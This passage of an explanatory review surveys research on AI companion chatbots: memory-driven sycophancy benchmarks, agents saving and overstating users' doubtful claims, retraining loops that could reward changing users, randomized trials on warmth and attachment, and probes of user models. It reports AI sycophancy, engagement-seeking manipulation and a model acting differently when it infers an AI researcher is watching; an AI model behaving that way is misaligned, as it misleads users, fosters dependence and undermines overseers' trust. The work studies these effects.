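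Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions over two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

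Each model answered without any context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile condensed from that history:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
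| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, the condensed profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. GPT 5.1's results show that memory does not always make a model more agreeable. Llama's results are harder to interpret because the researchers had to discard 38% of its chat histories, which had made it produce gibberish.

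How accurately a model inferred a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it agreed with the student. Even unrelated, machine-generated conversations made three of the models more sycophantic. A companion could therefore become more agreeable without an accurate picture of its user, or any picture at all. However, students found that a model's political explanations matched their own views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

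Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that user profiles increased inappropriate agreement, but their results for unrelated text were slightly different. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 percentage points, while a conversation with personal content raised it by about 2 points, even when it came from a different user. Personal talk may make a model more accommodating in general, which would matter for companions because most of their conversations are personal.

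Failure rates are much higher on other benchmarks, partly because their designers looked for difficult cases. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short lists of stored facts about a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the sycophancy cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. But a search procedure had selected cases likely to provoke failures, and a model failed a case if any of its three replies was bad. If each reply independently had a 60% chance of being bad, the model would fail 94% of cases.

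The failure rates therefore do not estimate how often memory causes sycophancy in ordinary use. Two other results are more useful for tracing the loop. Turning memory off greatly reduced sycophancy, so the stored facts contributed to it. Stored facts also affected answers to unrelated questions. The median model failed 53% of tests of this kind, though GPT-5.2 failed only 4%.

Filtering out loosely related memories would make a companion less likely to flatter a user because of its notes, but also less likely to use memories that would help her. When Pulipaka and colleagues allowed only close matches into the prompt, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

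*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions built from long conversations. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%, although half of the questions tested for repetitive answers, not sycophancy. With memory, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting factual errors that fitted a user's interests fell from 81 out of 100 to about 40, and its score for not siding with the user in moral disputes fell from 83 to between 43 and 51.

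Hu and colleagues also found that, after allowing for length, the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is the weight a model gives to each piece of text when computing its reply. The high attention to memories fits the other results, but it does not prove that a memory caused a bad answer. The software often retrieved memories unrelated to the question, so the model had to ignore them by itself.

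### When an agent writes the record itself

These benchmarks supply the stored facts in advance. In a self-reinforcing loop, the system also chooses what to store. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that step with 16 models in two personal-assistant programs. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim during a five-message chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so the claim could carry over only through notes the assistant had chosen to save.

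In one task, a user insisted that people should never throw belongings away and should catalogue everything instead. The assistant saved this as a preference. When it was later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it advised the client to catalogue every item.

The assistant's later answers relied on a claim in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim and 35.6% of runs where it had not. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of saving, because the assistant may tend to save claims it would have relied on anyway. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap narrowed to 28.4 percentage points.

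In a further test on one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction not to save such claims cut saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs in one program, and later failures from 35.3% to 29.3%. The drop in failures is larger than the drop in saving alone would explain. The instruction may also have made the assistant more careful in wording the notes it did save.

Saved notes often make a user's claim sound more certain than it was. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a fact. In 25%, it left out that the claim came from the user. A companion that did the same with feelings might turn "I've been useless this week" into "Has low self-worth". A later conversation would start from that note, with no sign that the user had been describing a single week.

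Newer models resisted the claims better. In one of the programs, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models, the failure rate was 40.8% when the assistant had saved the claim, compared with 16.8% when it had not. As models become less sycophantic in conversation, more of the remaining failures may come from claims they have saved.

### From beliefs to moods

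No published study appears to have put a false emotional note in a companion's memory and measured whether the user's mood moved towards it. Jain and colleagues mention the mirroring of feelings as a subject for later research, and Liu and colleagues tested the emotional record without measuring its effect on users. *ZifaMem* describes a mechanism in which recalled memories pushed the companion's simulated mood for eight seconds at a time, but this isn't evidence of what happens to a person's mood.

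The evidence is weakest on how the user responds. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* and the other benchmarks end with the model's reply, so they cannot show whether the user then responds in a similar way. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) goes further by having simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities talk to nine widely used chatbots. Replies that seemed supportive individually could reinforce the thinking or behaviour behind a user's problem, and the risk usually built up over several turns.

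This resembles the loop in the toy model, but it happened within single conversations, and language models played the users. A simulated patient may follow a chatbot's lead more readily than a real one, who has other people to talk to and can get bored. The simulation shows only half of the loop, that chatbots will keep supplying such replies when someone responds to them.

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that real users can enter a "single-person echo chamber", in which a chatbot returns their own interpretations in a distorted but persuasive form. The paper connects this to harm that clinicians have already seen, but acknowledges that much of its account is speculative and that nobody knows how common the process is.

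### When the next version learns from changed users

Retraining can extend the loop from one user's memory to everyone who uses the product. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's data caused by its own predictions or behaviour. Its example is a recommender whose developers measure how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by learning what people like, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict.

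A companion could change the data it is later trained on in two ways. Users who receive sombre replies for months may start to write more sombrely. The mix of users may also change, even if no individual does. Suppose a companion has 1,000 users, 200 of whom mainly talk about feeling low. If its gloomy tone drives away 300 of the others and none of the 200, the share of low-mood users rises from 20% to 29%. A developer who trains on the remaining conversations may conclude that users want gloom, and the next version may drive away more of the users who don't want it.

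The paper calls an incentive "hidden" when a system does not act on it, and warns that a change in training can reveal it. A companion whose training scores each reply separately has little opportunity to learn that a sombre answer today brings more messages next month. If training rewarded return visits several weeks later, the companion could learn this connection and then learn to change its users to earn reward.

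Experiments have tested parts of this process but not the whole. Williams and colleagues used new simulated conversations in each round of retraining, so they did not follow lasting changes in the same users from one version of the model to the next. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge instructed to reward values such as supportiveness. Compared with training that rewarded the opposite values, this raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and 3 points after 1,000.

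The experiment shows that a small bias in a reward can grow as training continues. However, the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and values picked at random had mixed effects. The training prompts stayed fixed, so no user changed in response to the model. Testing the full retraining loop would require following the same users through several versions of a companion, and no company has published such a study.

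## What happens to people over weeks of use?

Researchers have followed people through weeks of conversation with a chatbot whose weights stayed the same. In the most detailed work, Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with British adults in 2025. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

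Within each trial, the researchers randomly set how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship and whether people discussed personal matters or British policy. In the four-week trial, they also randomly gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier chats. They did not randomly assign people between the trials, so comparisons between four weeks and a single session provide weaker evidence than comparisons within a trial.

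### How a steering vector sets the dose

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Each of its layers turns the text so far into long lists of activations, and the software adds the steering vector, a list of the same length, at one layer:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair responding to the same prompt. One was meant to build a relationship with the user, for example through humour, simulated emotion or claims of lived experience, and the other was meant to avoid this. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely, without changing the model's weights.

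The multiplier λ controls how far the model's behavior departs from normal. The trials used five values from −1 to 1, and at 0 the model behaved normally. If a user mentioned a bad job interview, the model at 1 might claim it had been worrying about her all day, while at −1 it might list ways to prepare for the next one.

A written instruction could also have made the model warmer, but users can override instructions by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did this, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

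The vector also affected sycophancy. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as λ increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Participants with a warm chatbot probably also had one that agreed with them more, and the trials cannot separate the two effects.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but people can want something they don't enjoy, as when someone keeps checking a phone that bores them.

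Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking every Friday how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. They call this sadness separation distress and used it as their main measure of attachment.

In the first session, people found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking chatbots, and the rest came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two kinds.

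Separation distress, however, rose over the month in every group. It rose slightly faster with relationship-seeking chatbots and averaged 6 points higher with them. After four weeks, people who had talked to these chatbots also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship. A single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Sadness that the conversations are over means something different at that point than when more sessions are scheduled, so the trial gives only weaker evidence that attachment grows steadily from week to week. It gives good evidence that a relationship-seeking manner increases attachment, because the researchers assigned that manner at random.

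Participants felt more understood by the warm chatbots than by the others, by about 10 points on average. But that feeling declined over the month, fastest with the warm chatbots, whereas people in a deepening friendship would normally come to feel better understood.

The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the chatbot's servers were about to shut down, and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% chose to do it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. But people said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots at similar rates on average, partly because many did so even with the coldest version, so politeness may explain some of the goodbyes.

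Engagement and attachment were both highest at a λ of 0.5. At 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it, perhaps because strong displays of feeling from a machine put them off. A company that tested several levels of warmth and kept the most appealing would therefore tend to choose the one that also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28.

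### How many people showed signs of dependence

Averages can hide large differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues fitted separate trends in liking and wanting the chatbot for each participant. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more over time but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming.

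Roughly 25% of people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot showed this pattern, compared with roughly 21% of those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one. That is one extra case for every 23 people. When people discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one.

These figures reflect the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a point or two and whose sadness rose slightly in the final week would be counted. The pattern is at most an early warning, and is far from showing that 23% of people became dependent in a clinical sense. The increase with warm chatbots is still informative because the same loose criterion applied to every group.

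### Mood and wellbeing

Talking to a warm chatbot left people in a slightly better mood than talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. On standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, warm chatbots had no discernible benefit or harm compared with cold ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but very small differences between the two in either direction.

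The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings and personal problems for a month ended with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot once, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may not have harmed people directly, but that people may have missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations. This depends on comparing the two trials, whose participants might have differed in other ways.

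### What memory added

If a detailed record of the user were the main cause of attachment, the participants whose chatbot had memory should have become noticeably fonder of it. GPT-4o summarized their earlier conversations, including their preferences and emotions, and the software added these summaries to the chatbot's prompt with an instruction to use them. Participants rated how much the chatbot seemed to remember them at 84 on a 100-point scale with memory and 33 without.

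| Outcome, in points out of 100 | Warm instead of cold chatbot | Emotional instead of political topics | Memory instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 | No significant effect |
| Helpful | No significant effect | −4.3 | No significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

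Memory had no significant effect on people's psychosocial health, or on how much they liked the chatbot, how engaging they found it or how helpful it was. With about a thousand people in each group, the trial was large enough to detect a 3-point shift towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, so it would probably have detected a similar effect on liking.

Kirk and colleagues attribute the increases in attachment to relationship-seeking and emotional conversation. They conclude that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no effect. One explanation they offer is that warmth creates an illusion of being remembered. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13 points higher for seeming personalised.

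The steering vector was the same for everyone who received a given dose, so people became more attached to a chatbot whose warmth did not depend on anything it knew about them. This is substantial evidence against the idea that personalisation drives most of the harm. An operator who deleted every stored note but kept the chatbot's warm manner would probably remove little of this attachment.

The result does not rule out manipulation by adaptive emotional models. The chatbot remembered its users but was not trained to use those memories to keep them talking, whereas Williams and colleagues trained models to do this with short profiles in simulated experiments. Kirk and colleagues also paid participants to return each day, so the trial could not show whether memory makes people come back by choice. Four weeks of short chats gave the chatbot far less material than a companion would gather in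 a year.

### Training on first impressions

Developers often collect preferences after one reply or one short conversation, when the appeal of warmth is greatest. In this trial, the warm chatbots led by 11 points on engagement in the first session, nearly three times their lead at the end. A reward model trained on such early preferences would overestimate how much people keep enjoying warmth.

Collecting ratings later would reduce that error but still favour some warmth, since the warm chatbots remained slightly ahead in the twentieth session. Training on return visits instead of ratings could be worse, because a return visit may reflect how much users want the companion more than how much they like it. The companion could then earn reward by increasing attachment even as users enjoyed it less. Kirk and colleagues did not train any model this way, and the participants' stated intentions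 are only a rough guide to whether they would have returned without pay.

### Three weeks of agreement

The steering vector made the model both warmer and more sycophantic, so a separate experiment on sycophancy helps to interpret the result. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and varied only how they responded to people's views. The sycophantic version affirmed those views, the neutral version stayed impartial, and the challenging version questioned them.

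The finding about effort comes from a single conversation per person. The researchers asked 592 Americans to discuss a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then to imagine discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. People who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make that person understand them than people who had used the neutral one. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough.

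A longer trial assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where unquestioning support could do harm. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent no less time with others.

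That difference is small. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The comparison is also between two chatbots, so it does not by itself show that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

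Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the result to a change in what people compare their friends with. In the neutral group, people felt on average 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. People with a narrower gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives, but the researchers can't prove which came first because they did not control how understood people felt. People in the sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends or family.

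People felt increasingly understood by this chatbot over the three weeks, even though it forgot everything between conversations. This again suggests that a companion can affect relationships without keeping a lasting record of the user. The result conflicts with the British trial, where people felt less understood over time. The two trials used different language models, and the American participants always discussed personal problems, where affirmation may be more welcome than in a debate about policy.

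The researchers also let 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled, for three turns each. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Training on those choices would reward sycophancy, even though a few weeks of it made people slightly less satisfied with the company of others.

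### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

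They detected no significant effects of these assigned conditions. An association with how much people chose to use the chatbot drew press attention. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Cathy Mengying Fang, who co-wrote the study, warned against concluding that heavier use necessarily has bad effects. Her caution is justified because the researchers had not assigned anyone to use ChatGPT heavily, and lonely people may have talked to it more.

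The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so comparing voices and topics could not show whether ChatGPT had made everyone slightly lonelier or slightly less lonely.

### Evidence that companions help

Companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes related work in which the relief was greatest when users felt heard. It also cites structured mental health programmes that reduced anxiety and improved wellbeing, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support.

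Other activities may reduce loneliness as much as chatting with a chatbot, or more. Thomas's *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot* describes an experiment with college students. Those who texted another student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely, compared with about 2% for those who messaged a chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. So chatting with the chatbot may have helped no more than any brief daily routine would.

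*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to Replika, a companion app, or play word games every day for three weeks, and found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. A trial this small has less than an even chance of detecting an effect below about 0.3 standard deviations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. Since few people become emotionally attached to word games, continued use is a poor sign of attachment by itself.

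### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears once we account for how long they ran. A companion can make someone feel less alone for an evening without making her less lonely by the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues found that people's moods improved after conversations, but the same people showed no discernible benefit on monthly questionnaires. In Stanford HAI's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users, Stanford study finds*, the researcher Yutong Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which relieves a need briefly without meeting it.

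Over longer periods the evidence is less favourable, but also less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing and less time with others in person, and this reduced contact statistically accounted for most of the link between engagement and wellbeing. However, the survey measured later engagement, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so the loss of company may have come first, for example if a user talked to the companion more because her friends had moved away. The losses through sustained use were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier engagement, and nearly two-thirds of the original sample had dropped out.

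In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to test whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later disconnection. Both effects could be real and reinforce each other, but PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* quotes the researchers' warning that the analysis was exploratory.

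How helpful a companion looks also depends on the comparison, since it may seem helpful compared with an evening alone but unhelpful compared with texting another student. For someone with an active social life, an hour with a companion may replace an hour with friends, while a housebound person may have no company for it to replace. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. An average across such different people may describe few of them well. Vulnerability does not explain everything, however, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy affected people with weaker social ties more strongly.

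People also choose how much they use a chatbot, so heavy use can be linked to loneliness even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose 30 of 100 people are lonely before they start, and half of the lonely people become heavy users but only a fifth of the others do. Then 15 of the 29 heavy users (52%) are lonely, compared with 15 of the 71 light users (21%). A survey would find heavy users more than twice as likely to be lonely.

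Random assignment removes this problem, but it also limits what researchers can study. Kirk and colleagues gave people up to ten minutes a day with a chatbot they had not chosen and monitored their welfare throughout. The most worrying cases may be users who spend hours every night with a character they have shaped themselves, and ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign people to do that.

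## Can a companion's picture of its user be read?

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to spend years with a companion, so they have to inspect systems already in use to find out what a companion has learned about a long-term user. A developer can look up a mood score or a written note in a database. Reading the language model's activations requires access to the model and a trained probe, and researchers can easily mistake a pattern in the user's words for something the model has inferred. People without access to the database or the model can only watch how the companion behaves, but that can still reveal a good deal.

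### What stored records show

A numerical score is easy to look up but hard to interpret. If a user's valence is −0.4, a developer needs the original messages and the update rule to tell whether a bad week or a misread joke produced it. Notes are in plain language, so a user can check them herself if the product lets her see them.

The best evidence on real notes comes from ChatGPT, which many people use as a companion. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular users, who requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them. The data contained 2,050 notes about 65 of these people. Only 4% of the notes followed an explicit request, such as "remember" or "save", and ChatGPT wrote the rest without being asked.

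About half of the notes (52%) described something psychological, usually a wish or a plan. Emotions appeared in 14% of these, or roughly 7% of all notes. One note recorded that a user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family. Moods were probably rare because OpenAI's policy favours lasting details over passing ones. But a lasting detail can be more useful for manipulation than a passing mood. For example, another note recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly in big career decisions.

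Most of the notes had some basis in what users wrote. GPT-4o judged that 77% stated or paraphrased the user's words and 14% were logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, although some of those came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that he liked Nirvana. GPT-4o also treated earlier notes as part of a user's history, so a mistaken note could count as support for a later one.

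Dash and colleagues checked whether the notes had support, but not whether they left out anything important. Only about 9% of messages led to a note. A note that a sister forgot the user's birthday would pass their test even if no note mentioned the sister's apology the next day. A user who reads her notes can spot a false statement fairly easily, but to notice an omission she has to remember the missing conversation.

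### What users can see and correct

OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's memory. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that the 2026 version draws information from past conversations and updates it automatically. Users get a summary page with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes two controls for individual entries, "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that when ChatGPT uses a past chat in an answer, it lists that chat as a source.

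These controls let a user inspect the record, though Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI admits users cannot see all of it. The wording of "Don't mention this again" also leaves open whether the information stops influencing replies. A companion could stop mentioning a user's divorce and still be gentler, or more flattering, because of it.

Removing an inference can take several steps. Switching memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches memory back on, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*. While memory is off, ChatGPT still uses some context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories ChatGPT saved from it. A user who wants ChatGPT to forget a bad month may therefore have to delete both the saved memories and the chats they came from.

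Users have good reason to check the summary. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI scored the system's long-term accuracy at 75.1% in 2026, up from 52.2% in 2025. By that measure, the system still fails about a quarter of the time.

### How a probe reads activations

Stored notes do not show what the language model infers as it reads a new message. An auditor needs the model's activations to see that. The operator of a commercial companion can record them, but outsiders normally cannot. Outside researchers mostly work with open models, which anyone can run and inspect.

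To train a probe for hurt feelings, a researcher collects conversations and labels each one as showing hurt or not. She runs them through the language model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last word. A standard method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

P(hurt) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Suppose there were only two activations, 0.9 and 0.2, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. Then w·x + b would be 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, which gives a probability of about 75%. Real models have thousands of activations per layer. The researcher tests the probe on conversations she kept out of its training.

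### The user-model dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built the best-known probes of this kind. The probes predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Few real conversations come with reliable labels, so the researchers had language models play users with assigned attributes. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

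The researchers then put the readings on a dashboard called TalkTuner. It displayed the model's current estimate of each attribute beside the chat, with a confidence from 0 to 100%. The user could change an estimate, for example by setting the gender to male, and get a new answer to the same question.

To change an attribute in the model's picture of its user, the software shifted the model's activations along a direction that a second set of probes had learned. In tests with 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of the shift from the answers in 93% to 100% of cases. Some effects would have been hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

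The nineteen people who tried the dashboard generally liked seeing the estimates, which helped them spot biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Most were students or researchers with a background in science or technology, and other users might find the display confusing or upsetting. An estimate such as "lonely, 87%" beside a companion chat would also be much more personal than an estimate of the user's age group.

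### Why high accuracy can mislead

A probe could reach 96% accuracy even if the model had no internal picture of its user, because the conversation may reveal the trait being predicted. If someone playing an older adult keeps mentioning grandchildren and a pension, a program that counts words can predict the age group without a language model.

In October 2026, Garg tested this on the conversations from the dashboard study (*How High Is 0.6?*). A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases reached 92% to 98% accuracy. The published probes reached 94% to 98%, all within the classifier's margin of error. High accuracy was easy to reach because the study's researchers had instructed language models to write conversations that reflected the user's attribute.

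Garg proposes comparing a probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Headroom is the distance from floor to ceiling. A probe has to score above the floor before it counts as evidence that the model has worked out anything beyond those simple features. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is:

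share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose word counts score 0.95, the probe scores 0.96, and a perfect score of 1 is possible. On 1,000 conversations, the probe gets only ten more right than word counts do, a difference that could be due to chance. It recovers 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%, of the headroom between word counts and a perfect score. If word counts scored 0.50, the same probe would recover 0.46 / 0.50, or 92%, and the case for an internal representation would be much stronger.

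Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat had a detailed picture of its user. When words alone almost give the answer, a probe can score only slightly higher than a word-based classifier, whether or not the model has such a picture. Other probes passed the same kind of test. A probe for whether statements are true, trained on sentences comparing numbers, scored 0.97 on translations between Spanish and English, where the word-based classifier did no better than guessing.

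Chen and colleagues took the rise in accuracy at deeper layers as a sign that their probes were not just reading the raw text. But at the end of a conversation, deeper layers can contain more information from earlier words, so the rise could also come from clues that a word count would find. Their experiments with changed estimates are better evidence, because Garg's comparison concerns only what a probe can read.

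### Changing what the model infers

A probe can detect information about the user that does not affect the model's replies. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can change the activations that encode it while keeping the conversation the same. If the replies change as predicted, and random changes of the same size have less effect, that is evidence that the model uses the information, which the probe's accuracy alone cannot show.

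In September 2026, Holmov, Huang and colleagues built a method around this test in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They wanted to know what a model infers about a user, whether or not the inference is true, so they used the model's own answers as labels. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including the user's income, trust in AI and emotional state. They refer to the probabilities the model gave the options as its beliefs about the user.

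They then used two identical copies of the model. One copy read the conversation, and the software compressed its activations, h, into a list of 128 numbers, v. The other copy saw only the questions, and the software added a pattern built from those 128 numbers to its activations:

v = A × h

new activations = old activations + B × v

Training adjusted A and B until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the copy that had read the conversation. The weights of both copies stayed fixed, so any information about the user had to pass through the 128 numbers. Researchers could then read these numbers with probes, or edit them and see what happened.

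In the main test, they tried to change a belief, such as from middle to low income, and measured how often the model's answers about the user changed. They compared edits to the 128 numbers with similar edits to ordinary activations and with random changes:

| Model | Editing the 128 numbers | Editing ordinary activations | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
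| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The edits also affected ordinary replies. When the user's inferred income was changed from middle to low, one model recommended cheaper travel options. In another test, changing the user's inferred intentions altered how often the model refused the same requests. Changing the inferred gender had no more effect on refusals than a random change.

These results are better evidence of a working user model than reading accuracy is, but the edits were not very precise. In Llama, changing one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. The researchers had also trained B specifically to influence the model's answers. The experiment therefore shows that an inferred trait can influence a reply, but not how much the model relies on that trait in an ordinary chat. Removing the trace during real conversations and checking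 whether the personalisation disappears would test that more directly.

Such inferences can affect replies without appearing in them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that some models report less confidence about their own behaviour when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. Holmov and colleagues note that models rarely mention such inferences. Asking a companion to describe its user is therefore a poor substitute for inspecting the model.

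### Reading emotion

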